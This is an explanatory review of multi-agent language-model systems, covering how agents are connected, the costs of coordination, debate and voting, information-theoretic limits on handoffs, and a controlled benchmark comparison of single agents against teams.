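# Multi-agent LLM systems: coordination costs, conflicts between agents, and whether cross-verification helps

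## How language-model agents are combined, and what is claimed for it

In a multi-agent system, two or more language-model agents work on one task and pass messages or results to each other, or to a component that combines them. Coding assistants and research tools use this design, as do experimental "software companies" in which models fill every role. Supporters expect a team of agents to make fewer mistakes than one agent because its members can specialise, work at the same time and check one another's work. Critics argue that the overhead of messages and checking outweighs the benefits, and that one agent with the same computing power would often do as well.

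A language model continues text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. It can take only a limited number of tokens into account at once, and this limit is called its context window. The instructions, the conversation so far, any documents and the model's own earlier reasoning all have to fit within it. The quality of the model's output can drop well before the window is full. *Building multi-agent systems*, a developer guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, uses the term "context pollution" for the build-up of material that one part of a job needed and the next part does not.

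A large language model (LLM) by itself only produces text, so it needs tools to act. A tool call is output in a fixed format, such as a search query or a command to run code. The surrounding program carries out the call and puts the result back into the context window. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, in which it reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next step. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's definition of agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

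*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines a system as single-agent when all perception, planning and action run through one sequential loop under one model instance. An agent that uses many tools or corrects its own drafts is still one agent. A second agent has its own loop and history, and works only from the information it receives.

### Four ways to connect agents

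A single agent might be given a small task, such as reporting on whether a company's accounts look healthy. It reads the annual filing, searches recent news, looks up some figures on operations and writes the report. It does all this in one history, so everything it has read is still available when it writes. This helps it notice if a news story contradicts a footnote in the filing, but becomes a problem if the filing runs to 300 pages.

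With several agents, the designer has to decide who may send messages to whom. This pattern is the topology, and Kim and colleagues distinguish four:

- In an independent system the agents never hear from each other. Each examines the company separately, and an aggregator joins the results. The aggregator that Kim and colleagues tested only strings the outputs together, without comparing them or taking a vote, so a wrong profit figure can go straight into the report.
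- In a centralised system an orchestrator divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. One agent gets the regulatory news, another the filings, a third the operations. The orchestrator reads what they return and can send them back for another round, but they cannot message each other.
- A decentralised system has no orchestrator. Every agent can message every other agent, and they read each other's findings and revise until they agree on a report.
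- A hybrid system keeps the orchestrator and adds some direct channels. The news agent can ask the filings agent whether a lawsuit appears in the notes without going through the orchestrator.

The number of model calls grows with the number of agents and the number of rounds they run. If each agent can take up to *k* steps, a single agent makes on the order of *k* calls and *n* independent agents make on the order of *nk*. The total is on the order of *rnk* with an orchestrator that runs *r* rounds, and *dnk* with *d* rounds of discussion among equals.

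Assembly lines fit none of the four neatly, though early systems used them and researchers still test them. In the "sequential" version described in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking* (Tran and Kiela, 2026), a planner breaks a question into ordered steps, each worker does one step and passes its result forward, and an aggregator writes the answer.

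All of these designs have handoffs, the points at which one agent passes work or information to another. The receiving agent gets a message without the history behind it. If the filings agent writes "debt stable" and leaves out a large loan due in March, later agents can find out about the loan only by going back to the filing.

### How agents check each other

Cross-verification means checking one agent's output against another's, or having another agent check it. In the simplest form, voting, several agents answer the same question, such as whether a company can pay the debts due next year, and the program takes the most common answer. Voting requires answers that a program can compare, such as "yes" or "4.2 million", so it can't choose among three ten-page reports that all differ.

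Debate adds communication, with agents answering, reading each other's answers and revising over several rounds. A reviewer reads finished work and sends back comments. A verifier has the narrower job of deciding whether the work meets stated criteria, for instance by recomputing every ratio in the report from the filing. In its guide, Anthropic recommends giving a verifier the finished work, the criteria and the tools to test it, but not an account of how the main agent produced it. It also warns that verifiers most often fail by running one or two tests, seeing them pass and declaring success. In a centralised system, the orchestrator can also check the work, since every part goes through it. Whether it does so or just combines the parts depends on its instructions and on the model.

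Any of these can drive a reflection loop, in which an agent criticises an output, the same agent or another revises it, and the cycle repeats. How well the loop works depends heavily on where the criticism comes from. External checks such as unit tests, compilers and proof checkers add information that no model produced. A second copy of the same model, given the same text, may well miss an error for the same reason the first copy made it.

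### Where the claims come from

Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, set out the usual case for teams before arguing against much of it. Four benefits do most of the work:

- Specialised roles. An agent with a narrow instruction and a few tools should do its part better than a generalist. Anthropic's guide puts the point where one agent starts to struggle at roughly 20 tools.
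- Parallel work. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) is an extended case for this one, on grounds of accuracy, waiting time and computer memory.
- Protection of each agent's context. In Anthropic's example a customer-support agent needs one fact from an order history of over 2,000 tokens. A separate agent reads the history and returns 50 to 100 tokens, and the rest never enters the main agent's window.
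- Mutual checking, in any of the forms above.

Anthropic reports, in the post that Willison quotes, that parallel searching cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries. In its guide, the company warns that multi-agent systems often take longer overall than a single agent. Both can be true because the 90% figure compares agents working in parallel with agents working one after another.

The claim that debate improves answers comes largely from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). Several copies of one model answer a question separately. The program then shows each copy the others' answers, asks for an updated answer, and repeats. One example asks for the total number of gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy guesses 225 and the other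 calculates 595. After reading both solutions, the first copy makes a new mistake and answers 560, while the second keeps its answer. In the next round, both give the correct answer, 595.

Du and colleagues tested debate among three agents over two rounds, using the GPT-3.5 model of early 2023. Debate raised accuracy on arithmetic from 67.0% for a single agent to 81.8%, and on school maths problems from 77.0% to 85.0%. A majority vote without discussion reached 69.0% and 81.0%. Voting alone therefore produced half of the gain on the school problems, and the other four points are within the margin of error for a test of 100 questions. On arithmetic, debate beat voting by 12.8 points, a gain that is harder to attribute to chance or voting. In some cases every agent started out wrong and the group still reached the right answer, which a vote cannot achieve. In others, the debate settled on a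 wrong answer that every agent confidently affirmed.

Two 2023 papers made the case for specialised roles by simulating software companies. *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) runs a chain of design, coding and testing in which agents work in pairs. One agent gives instructions, the other carries them out, and they talk until they agree. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) has agents act as product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and tester. These agents exchange documents in fixed formats instead of chatting, because Hong and colleagues feared that free conversation would distort information, as in a game of telephone.

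Both teams tested whether the roles mattered. On two tasks, Hong and colleagues found that an engineer agent alone scored 1.0 out of 4 for working code, and that adding three more roles raised the score to 4.0 and the cost from $0.92 to $1.39. Qian and colleagues removed the role descriptions from all the agents' instructions, and the combined quality score fell from 0.395 to 0.221. They kept all the agents, so this test measured the value of the role descriptions. For example, a programmer agent built graphical interfaces when told to prefer them and wrote command-line programs otherwise. A developer could give the same instruction to a single agent.

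Each team also found its own system well ahead of the other's. In Hong and colleagues' tests on seven tasks, MetaGPT scored 3.75 out of 4 for working code, and ChatDev scored 2.25. In Qian and colleagues' tests on a different and much larger set of tasks, 88% of ChatDev's programs compiled and ran, compared with 41% of MetaGPT's. Neither result is much of a guide to how the designs rank in general.

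In early versions of MetaGPT, the agents' reviews missed errors. Hong and colleagues then had the engineer agent run its code against tests and fix what failed, with at most three retries. Success on two sets of short programming problems rose by 4.2 and 5.4 percentage points. This improvement has less to do with teamwork, because it came from an external check that a single agent can also run.

### Three costs

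Coordination overhead is the extra turns, tokens, time or money that a multi-agent system uses compared with a single agent on the same task. It comes from giving several agents the same background, passing messages between them and summarising work at each handoff. Anthropic says multi-agent systems use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent, and Kim and colleagues measured overhead of 58% to 515%, depending on how the agents were connected.

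Agents that work separately also produce conflicting outputs. Suppose the filings agent reports revenue for the financial year and the news agent reports it for the calendar year. The orchestrator then has two different numbers, both correct, and has to work out why they differ. Conflicts are worse when agents change things as well as describe them. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, a programming tool in which several instances of the model can edit the same project and interfere with each other's work. Developers can give each instance its own copy of the project or its own files, though Epoch AI regards this as a stopgap.

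Agents can also get stuck in loops without making progress. Qian and colleagues found agents swapping roles, repeating instructions and sending empty replies, and ended each subtask after ten rounds or after two revisions that left the code unchanged. A loop can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. When Du and colleagues asked a single model to reflect on its own work, accuracy on arithmetic rose, but accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 63.9% to 57.7%. The margins of error overlap, so the drop is only tentative evidence of harm.

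### Why the baseline decides the verdict

Much of the disagreement is about what to compare a team with. The weakest usual baseline is a greedy pass: one call to the model, which picks the likeliest token at each step and gives one answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, showed how much room that leaves. They sampled the same model many times with some randomness, ignored the reasoning and kept the most common final answer:

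$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

Here $a_i$ is the answer from sample $i$, and $m$ is the number of samples. This method, called self-consistency, uses no roles, messages or orchestrator. With 40 samples, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model on school maths problems to 74.4%, from 56.5% with a single greedy answer. A multi-agent system that scored 70% on the same test would beat the single answer by 13.5 points but score 4.4 points below self-consistency.

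Self-consistency works when a model's correct answers agree and its wrong answers differ. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right only 30% of the time, where the correct answer still wins the vote because the errors are all different. If the errors cluster on one value, taking more samples reinforces the mistake. A team of agents built on one model can have the same problem.

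Jwalapuram and colleagues use five-sample self-consistency as their baseline, which is far more demanding than a greedy pass but does not equalise the resources used. A matched budget equalises one stated resource. Tran and Kiela fix the number of tokens *B* available for reasoning, excluding prompts and final answers. The single agent gets all of *B* in one call, and each of *k* workers in a chain gets *B*/*k*. If anything, this favours the team, because the background that each worker must reread does not count towards the budget. Kim and colleagues match the total number of steps instead. Neither approach equalises waiting time, and a user in a hurry may be happy to use more tokens for a faster answer.

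Epoch AI raises a serious objection to treating extra tokens as a confound. It argues that the purpose of using several agents is to spend more tokens than one agent can use well in a single context. If that is right, giving the single agent a bigger budget will not help it much. This claim is about particular models in August 2025, and experiments can test it by raising the single agent's budget and checking whether its performance keeps improving.

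The evidence comes from five kinds of work. Mathematical proofs can show that passing messages adds no information beyond what one agent already had, assuming that agent uses its whole context perfectly, which real models do not. Controlled comparisons, which change the topology while keeping the model, tools and budget fixed, are the best way to isolate a cause, at least for the tasks and models tested. In other experiments, researchers test whether a single mechanism works, such as a vote or a reviewer, but not whether a system built around it is worth the money. Researchers also read traces, the full records of individual runs, to see how teams break down, although a team's failures do not show how a single agent would have done on the same job. Companies observe these systems doing real work on a scale that no laboratory matches, but they mostly publish results from internal tests that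 outsiders cannot rerun.

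## What mathematics says about dividing work and checking it

### Why a message cannot carry more than its source

Suppose one agent has read a company's whole annual filing and a second agent has read only the first agent's summary. The first agent could work out anything the second can, because it could reason from the same summary. Tran and Kiela use this observation to prove that, under ideal conditions, one agent with the full context does at least as well as a team that passes messages.

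Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* the full context, including any reasoning so far, and *M* the messages that the agents in a team pass on. The agents write their messages from the context, perhaps with some randomness, so $M = g(C)$, and *M* has no connection to *Y* except through *C*. A theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, then applies:

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

The mutual information $I(Y;C)$ measures how much knowing *C* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. Processing *C* into messages can lose some of that information but can't add to it.

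Let $P_e(X)$ be the lowest error rate that any decision rule can achieve if it sees only *X*. An agent that has *C* can generate the messages *M* itself and apply the best rule for reading them, which achieves $P_e(M)$. It may also have a better rule available, so $P_e(C) \le P_e(M)$. The two are equal if the messages keep everything in *C* that is relevant to the question.

*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) proves a more general version. The agents can form any network without loops, and some can bring in outside information, such as the result of a database query. No such network can beat a single decision-maker who sees all the same information and draws the best possible conclusions from it.

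They also calculate exactly how much a message loses. Suppose a system reports a probability for each possible answer, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. The expected extra penalty from seeing *M* instead of *C* is $I(Y;C \mid M)$, the information about the answer that is in the context but missing from the message. These losses are never negative, and they add up along a chain of agents. Ten handoffs can still lose less in total than a single summary, if the handoffs keep all the relevant information and the summary omits almost all of it.

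Ao and colleagues found that a single GPT-4.1 mini agent correctly answered 90.7% of 200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Relays of two and three agents scored 41.2% and 43.5%, and a relay of five scored 22.5%, which is no better than guessing among four options. The theorem predicts the direction of this change but not its size. A three-agent variant labelled "posterior", the statistical term for probabilities given the evidence, scored 75.2%. This suggests that much of the lost accuracy was due to what the agents wrote to each other, and that a better relay might lose far less of it.

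### Real models are not ideal readers

The proof compares the best possible uses of *C* and *M*, but a language model may fall well short of the best possible use of a long context. Tran and Kiela represent this with a degraded context $\tilde{C}$, a version of *C* in which some relevant material is hard to recover. The inequality guarantees that *C*, but not $\tilde{C}$, is at least as informative as the messages. If several agents each read a short, clean part of the filing, their combined notes may be more informative than one agent's muddled reading of all 300 pages.

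How far a model falls short depends on the task. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, gave the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b arithmetic problems preceded by up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose. The share of wrong numbers stayed between 3.5% and 6.0% at every length. But the instructions, placed before the prose, also asked for a final line in a set format, and the share of responses without that line rose from zero to 25.5% at 63,000 tokens. In 47 of those 51 responses, the number was right.

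The proof also doesn't account for the work needed to extract information. The product of two large primes determines both factors, yet finding them can take months of computing. Similarly, a model can improve by thinking for longer or taking more samples, without new evidence. Messages between agents are one way to use that extra computation. The information argument therefore can't determine how debate compares with voting when both use the same number of tokens, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, treats this as a question for experiments.

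### Three ways a team can gain

In an ordinary debate, every agent gets the same prompt. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that the transcript of such a debate adds no information about the answer beyond what the prompt contains. The agents produce the transcript from the prompt and random sampling, and the sampling is unrelated to which answer is correct. The same holds if the agents also have private material that, even taken together, adds nothing to the prompt. Debate could still produce a real gain in three ways.

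One is to split the evidence. Suppose three agents each hold the result of a fair coin toss, written as 0 or 1, and the question is whether the number of 1s is odd. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) of three bits:

$$Y = X_1 \oplus X_2 \oplus X_3$$

An agent that knows only one or two of the three bits can only guess, because the missing bits could still turn the answer either way. All three bits together settle the answer, so a single agent that could see them all would not need the others. An orchestrator that hears from only two of the agents has learned nothing useful about the answer, even if both reported perfectly. Real evidence is rarely this extreme, but the example shows why testing each agent's contribution separately can miss the value of pooling. To gain that value, agents that hold separate parts of the evidence still have to disclose them, pass them on intact and combine them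 correctly.

Ao and colleagues prove that a critic that only rereads the existing material can't lower the best achievable error rate, while a program test or an outside validator can if its result adds new information. On questions about an invented knowledge base, GPT-4.1 mini scored 24.3% without a lookup tool and 82.7% with one. A single agent can use the same tool, so a fair comparison with a multi-agent system gives it to both. Extra information can make a real model less accurate, although it could not do so for an ideal reader. On the MMLU questions, giving the single agent access to Wikipedia lowered its accuracy from 90.7% to 87.2%.

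The last route is to combine agents whose errors are less correlated, such as agents that run on different models. Even if they all have the same evidence, they misread it in different places, so a vote can cancel some of the mistakes.

*ALIGN* (2026) compares one agent that draws *k* samples with several agents that share the same *k* samples between them. A "principal" sets the task and ranks the answers that the agents submit. The paper proves that for any set of rules the principal could use with one agent, there are rules for several agents that serve the principal at least as well once every agent plays its best strategy. The agents have their own preferences about which answer to submit, though these partly match the principal's, and competition between the agents can work in the principal's favour. This theorem does not contradict the proof by Ao and colleagues, because the single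 decision-maker in that proof has no such preferences and sees everything.

### What the messages cost

To match a debate's budget, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the number of independent samples that use as many tokens as the debate. Suppose one sample consists of a prompt of *c* tokens and an answer of $\ell$ tokens. A debate among *K* agents over *T* rounds makes *KT* calls of this size. From the second round on, each agent also reads the previous answers of its *K* − 1 peers. Dividing the total by the cost of one sample gives

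$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r, \qquad r = \frac{\ell}{c+\ell}$$

where *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in a sample. With five agents, three rounds and *r* = 0.5, the calls account for 15 samples and the reading for another 2 × 5 × 4 × 0.5 = 20. The debate costs as much as 35 single samples. A comparison with a vote among five samples would give the debate seven times the budget of its rival.

Token use depends heavily on *r*. In the author's own tests, debates of this shape used about 22 samples' worth of tokens, so *r* was a little under 0.2. With short prompts and long chains of reasoning, *r* approaches 1 and token use approaches 55 samples' worth. If the agents reread the entire history in each round instead of only the latest answers, token use at *r* = 0.5 rises from 35 samples' worth to 52.5, and the number of tokens read grows with the square of the number of rounds. The smaller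 debates of Du and colleagues, with three agents and two rounds, would use nine samples' worth at *r* = 0.5.

### How errors compound along a chain

If a task has ten steps, each step succeeds 95% of the time, and any one failure ruins the result, the whole task succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). This is true whether one agent does all ten steps or ten agents do one each, but handoffs between agents add another source of failure.

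Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, isolate that source with a yes-or-no question. They measure accuracy *p* by its margin over guessing, $\mu = 2p - 1$, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for perfect accuracy. If a receiver misreads a message with probability *e*, the handoff multiplies the margin by $\gamma = 1 - 2e$. After *L* handoffs the margin is

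$$\mu_L = \gamma^L \mu_0$$

An agent that is right 90% of the time has a margin of 0.8. If each handoff has a 5% chance of a misreading, $\gamma$ is 0.9. Accuracy falls to about 74% after five handoffs, where the margin is 0.47, and to about 64% after ten. This assumes that no agent along the way adds new information. An agent that checks the figure against the filing can reverse the decline.

A single agent avoids handoffs, but its context keeps growing. Anchan and Sen compare these two sources of loss, using a ledger with *L* transactions as their example. They define loss as the negative logarithm of the chance of success. Each transaction adds *d* tokens to the single agent's context, and each extra token raises its loss per step by $\lambda$. In the team, a fresh agent handles each transaction, starting from a summary of *u* tokens, and each handoff adds a fixed loss *h*.

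At transaction *t*, the single agent carries $d(t-1)$ tokens of old material, and the fresh agent carries *u*. The difference in loss is therefore $\lambda(d(t-1)-u)$. Adding this up from the second transaction to the last, and subtracting *h* for each handoff, gives the team's advantage:

$$(L-1)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda dL - \lambda u - h\right)$$

This is positive when $L > 2(h+\lambda u)/(\lambda d)$. With *d* = 400, *u* = 300, *h* = 0.02 and $\lambda$ = 0.000005, the right-hand side is 21.5, so the team does better than the single agent on tasks of 22 or more transactions. Anchan and Sen chose these values as plausible illustrations. In a long task, it is best for each agent to handle about $\sqrt{2h/(\lambda d)}$ transactions, or four to five at these values, rather than hand off after every one. If $\lambda$ is zero, meaning that a longer context does no harm, the team never does better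 than the single agent. Tran and Kiela's conclusion is this special case of the model.

One test supports the mathematical model. Anchan and Sen measured how quickly gpt-oss-20b's reliability fell on a ledger task and how much each handoff reduced it. From these measurements they predicted that a team of agents handling five transactions each would become more accurate than a single agent at about ten transactions. When they ran ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 transactions, the team was more accurate at all three lengths, and its success rate was always within nine percentage points of the prediction. They didn't test ledgers shorter than 20 transactions, so they haven't confirmed that a single agent does better on short ones.

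The benefit in this model comes from the fresh context, so one agent could get it by clearing its own history and continuing from a note. The quality of the note matters a great deal in very long tasks, because with *L* agents in a row, success can't exceed $e^{-(L-1)h}$, where *h* is the loss per handoff, however good each agent is. For a million steps, a loss of one in a million per handoff caps success at 37%. Anchan and Sen use this to explain how Meyerson and colleagues completed a million-step version of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle without an error. Their agents passed on the full position of the disks instead of a summary that could leave something out.

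### Large teams on a fixed budget

A central aggregator also has a limited context window. If the window holds 100,000 tokens and each report takes 2,000, the aggregator can read only 50 reports, however large the budget. The designer can arrange a larger team as a tree, in which small groups report to local aggregators that report further up. Liu and colleagues prove that a tree has no advantage over a central aggregator with unlimited context because, as before, summaries on the way up can only lose information. They then ask when a tree is worth using if context is limited.

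In their model each local aggregator takes a majority vote among *b* agents. For agents that are only slightly better than guessing, each layer of the tree multiplies the margin by

$$\alpha = \gamma\left(\rho + (1-\rho)f_b\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is again the reliability of messages, $\rho$ is the correlation between the agents' errors, and $f_b$ is the amplification from a vote among independent agents. For groups of five, $f_b$ is 1.875. If messages are poor, with $\gamma$ = 0.6, independent agents still give $\alpha$ = 1.125, so each layer improves the answer a little. At a correlation of 0.24, $\alpha$ drops just below 1. Every added layer then brings the result closer to a coin toss, and a larger team does worse than a smaller one.

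A tree that improves from layer to layer may still do worse than a single agent given the same budget. Liu and colleagues assume that a single agent's margin grows in proportion to its budget raised to a power $\beta$. The tree's margin grows with the number of agents raised to the power $s = \log\alpha / \log b$, so the tree can outperform the single agent only if $s > \beta$. With good messages ($\gamma$ = 0.9), little correlation ($\rho$ = 0.1) and groups of five, $s$ is about 0.3, so doubling the number of agents raises the margin by about 23%. If doubling one agent's thinking budget raises its margin by more than that, the single agent is the better use of the budget. Liu and colleagues also prove that $s$ cannot exceed ½ in trees of this kind, so no such tree wins in this range if doubling a single agent's budget raises its margin by 41% or more.

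Even when $s > \beta$, the tree needs a minimum budget before it has an advantage, and this minimum rises as messages use more tokens. Each agent should use $\beta/(s-\beta)$ times as many tokens on its own work as the tree uses per agent on communication. For $s = 0.3$, this ratio is 2 when $\beta = 0.2$ and 14 when $\beta = 0.28$, so a team whose $s$ is only slightly above $\beta$ should have fewer, stronger agents. For a fixed group size, the best message length stays the same or rises as the budget grows. Longer messages leave fewer tokens for agents, but they preserve more information at every layer, and a larger tree has more layers.

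These results cover yes-or-no answers, majority votes and agents whose margins are still small. Liu and colleagues tested them only in simulations built on the same assumptions. The exact thresholds shouldn't guide spending yet, but the model gives a reason to measure error correlation and message quality before adding agents.

### Voting when agents share errors

Suppose five agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are right:

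$$10(0.7^3)(0.3^2) + 5(0.7^4)(0.3) + 0.7^5 = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837$$

The vote raises accuracy from 70% to about 84%, and with enough agents accuracy would approach 100%. If each agent is right only 40% of the time, voting on a yes-or-no question lowers accuracy to 32%.

Agents that run on the same model tend to fail on the same questions. For *K* agents whose results have variance $\sigma^2$ and pairwise correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is $\sigma^2(1+(K-1)\rho)/K$. Setting this equal to the variance for a number of independent agents gives the effective number of voters, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi defines it:

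$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

At a correlation of $\rho = 0.2$, five agents are equivalent to 2.8 independent agents, and 100 agents are equivalent to 4.8. Adding more agents can never raise this number above $1/\rho$, which is five here.

This formula describes the spread of an average, but it doesn't determine the accuracy of a vote. Anchan and Sen calculate that accuracy for a simple kind of dependence, in which all agents give the same result with probability $\rho$ and answer independently otherwise. At a correlation of $\rho = 0.2$, the five agents above reach 81% accuracy instead of 84%, and adding more agents can't raise accuracy above 94%.

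Other kinds of dependence with the same correlation can be much worse. Suppose the model is wrong slightly more than half the time on 51% of the questions and wrong 9% of the time on the rest. Its average accuracy is still about 70%, and the correlation between samples is still about 0.2. A very large majority vote gets all the hard questions wrong and the rest right, so its accuracy is 49%, well below that of a single agent. Anchan and Sen prove a bound showing that this is about the worst result possible for this average accuracy and correlation. If the errors were spread so that the model had the same averages but was right more often than not on every question, a large vote would be perfect. Predicting the value of voting therefore requires knowing how errors are distributed over questions, as well as the average correlation.

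Instead of adding more votes, one agent can think for longer, but this also has a limit. In an example from Anchan and Sen, a single answer is wrong 16.1% of the time, and unlimited thinking would lower this to 8%. With the simple kind of dependence, a large vote still fails at a rate of $\rho$ × 16.1%, where $\rho$ is the correlation between errors, and it beats long thinking at the same budget if $\rho$ is below about 0.5. Experiments on voting and debate have measured how strongly real models' errors correlate.

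Independence also explains a theorem by Tang and colleagues, in which a team's relative advantage grows without limit as a task gets longer. Anchan and Sen point out that the agents in that theorem all work on the same steps instead of dividing the work. Several agents attempt each step, and an aggregator can often pick out a correct attempt if there is one. With three independent agents, 90% accuracy per step and a perfect aggregator, success over 20 steps rises from 12% to 98%. This takes three times as many calls, and the gain shrinks if the agents tend to fail on the same steps.

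### When a round of debate lowers accuracy

Let *p* be the share of agents that are right before a round of debate. During the round, each wrong agent becomes right with probability *a*, and each right agent becomes wrong with probability *b*. The expected share afterwards is

$$p' = p(1-b) + (1-p)a$$

The change, $p' - p$, equals $(1-p)a - pb$. It is zero at

$$p^* = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

and negative whenever *p* is above that value. Suppose debate corrects 30% of wrong agents and misleads 10% of right ones. The threshold is then 0.3/0.4, or 75%. Agents that start at 70% rise to 72% after one round. Agents that start at 85% fall to 81%, even though debate is three times as likely to correct a wrong agent as to mislead a right one, because at 85% there are many more right agents to mislead. Further rounds bring both groups closer to 75%.

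Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's proof assumes that *a* and *b* stay constant however many peers agree. Real agents probably respond to the size of the majority, so the threshold is best treated as an explanation for why the same debate method can help a weak model and harm a strong one. Counts of changed answers are also poor evidence of persuasion. If the agents ignored each other and answered again at random with 70% accuracy, 70% of the wrong answers would become right and 30% of the right ones would become wrong. The formula would give a threshold of 70%, and average accuracy would not change.

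Debate can also make the final vote less accurate without changing the agents' average accuracy. Suppose the five agents, each right 70% of the time, copy randomly chosen peers. Their average accuracy stays at 70%, but as they move towards a single shared answer, the vote's accuracy falls from 84% towards 70%. Anchan and Sen cite a related proof by Choi and colleagues that, under certain conditions, debate leaves the agents' expected belief in the right answer unchanged.

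An external check can raise the threshold by blocking bad changes. If a verifier approves 90% of changes from a wrong answer to a right one, but only 30% of changes from a right answer to a wrong one, the rates in the example become *a* = 0.27 and *b* = 0.03. The threshold rises from 75% to 90%, and agents that start at 85% now improve to 86.5%.

### What a reviewer adds

Suppose a solver gets 80 of 100 questions right. A reviewer catches 70% of the errors but rejects 10% of the right answers. It accepts 72 right answers and 6 wrong ones, so 92% of the accepted work is correct. It rejects 14 wrong answers and 8 right ones.

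The accepted answers are more accurate, but 22 questions now have no answer. If the solver tries these again and the system keeps every new answer without review, at least 8 of the 22 (36%) must be right to make up for the correct answers the reviewer rejected.

| What happens after a rejection | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No reviewer | 80 |
| Second attempts are right 80% of the time | 89.6 |
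| Second attempts are right on 90% of the questions that the solver first got right and 20% of those it first got wrong | 82 |
| The reviewer catches only 35% of errors, and second attempts are right 80% of the time | 84 |

The 89.6 result assumes that a question the solver has just got wrong is no harder than any other. If such questions are harder, most of the gain disappears. Much of it also disappears if the reviewer shares half of the solver's blind spots (last row). Anchan and Sen use a similar calculation but assume that the verifier never rejects a right answer, which would give 91.2 in the most favourable case.

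Their model also includes the hypothesis, which they haven't tested, that a reviewer with a fresh context shares fewer of the solver's errors than a solver checking its own work. If this is true, a separate reviewer can help a real model even without bringing new evidence, although the proof by Ao and colleagues rules out this gain for an ideal reader.

The favourable case takes 222 model calls (100 solutions, 100 reviews and 22 second attempts). A majority vote among three independent solvers would also be right 89.6% of the time on yes-or-no questions, but would take 300 calls. So using a reviewer can take less compute than voting if the reviewer's calls are no longer than the solver's. Reviews that involve running tests or recomputing every figure may take much more.

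A system can also pass rejected answers to a person instead of trying again. Ao and colleagues prove that the best policy is to do this whenever the expected loss from an automatic answer exceeds the cost of human review. In the example, 64% of rejected answers are wrong, compared with 8% of accepted ones. If human review costs a fifth as much as a wrong answer, the system should send the rejected answers to a person and release the accepted ones. Disagreement between agents, or a long discussion, is a good reason to call in a person only if it predicts a wrong answer.

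## A controlled comparison of five ways to organise agents

Proofs cannot settle how much real agents lose at handoffs or gain from dividing the work. In the largest experiment comparing topologies directly, Kim and colleagues ran a single agent and four kinds of team (independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid) on the same tasks. Their first version, from December 2025, covered 180 configurations, each combining one model, one architecture and one benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). They later added two benchmarks, which brought the total to 260 configurations.

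Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) published the larger experiment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. Its main finding is that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. They call this "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". The journal abstract gives the same main figures as the expanded preprint but omits a penalty for teams on tasks with many tools, which the preprint's abstract lists as one of three main patterns.

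### What was equal and what was not

The nine models came from OpenAI (GPT-5 and two smaller versions), Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro) and Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5). Every architecture got the same task prompts and tools. Four benchmarks, nine models and five architectures make 180 configurations. The two later benchmarks add 80 more, using only eight models because Anthropic had withdrawn Sonnet 3.7 by then.

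Kim and colleagues also tried to give every architecture the same computing budget. They report a mean of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial and equal limits on total steps, but the settings they list don't fit equal limits well. A single agent could take at most 10 steps. A decentralised team of three agents could take 27, with three rounds and three steps per agent in each round. The three workers in a centralised team could take 45 over five rounds, not counting the orchestrator's steps.

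Total tokens were not equal either. Kim and colleagues calculate that single agents had 3.1 times as many successes per token as centralised teams. The two succeeded about equally often, so the centralised teams must have used about three times as many tokens. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classifies the budgets in this experiment as only "approximately matched".

This mismatch favours the teams, which makes their losses more convincing. A single agent with 45 steps might have closed some of the gap in the cases where the teams won.

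### Results by task

The table gives the single agent's success rate, averaged over models, and the relative change for the best and worst kind of team.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Questions for a junior financial analyst | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across many websites | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
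| Workbench | Office tasks such as email and calendars | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Jobs on a computer's command line | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported bugs in real software | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

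Across all benchmarks and team types, the mean change was −0.3%. Relative changes make gains from a low base look large. With centralised teams, scores rose from 34.9% to 63.1% on finance (+80.8%) and fell from 56.8% to 28.2% on PlanCraft (−50.3%), though both are changes of about 28 percentage points.

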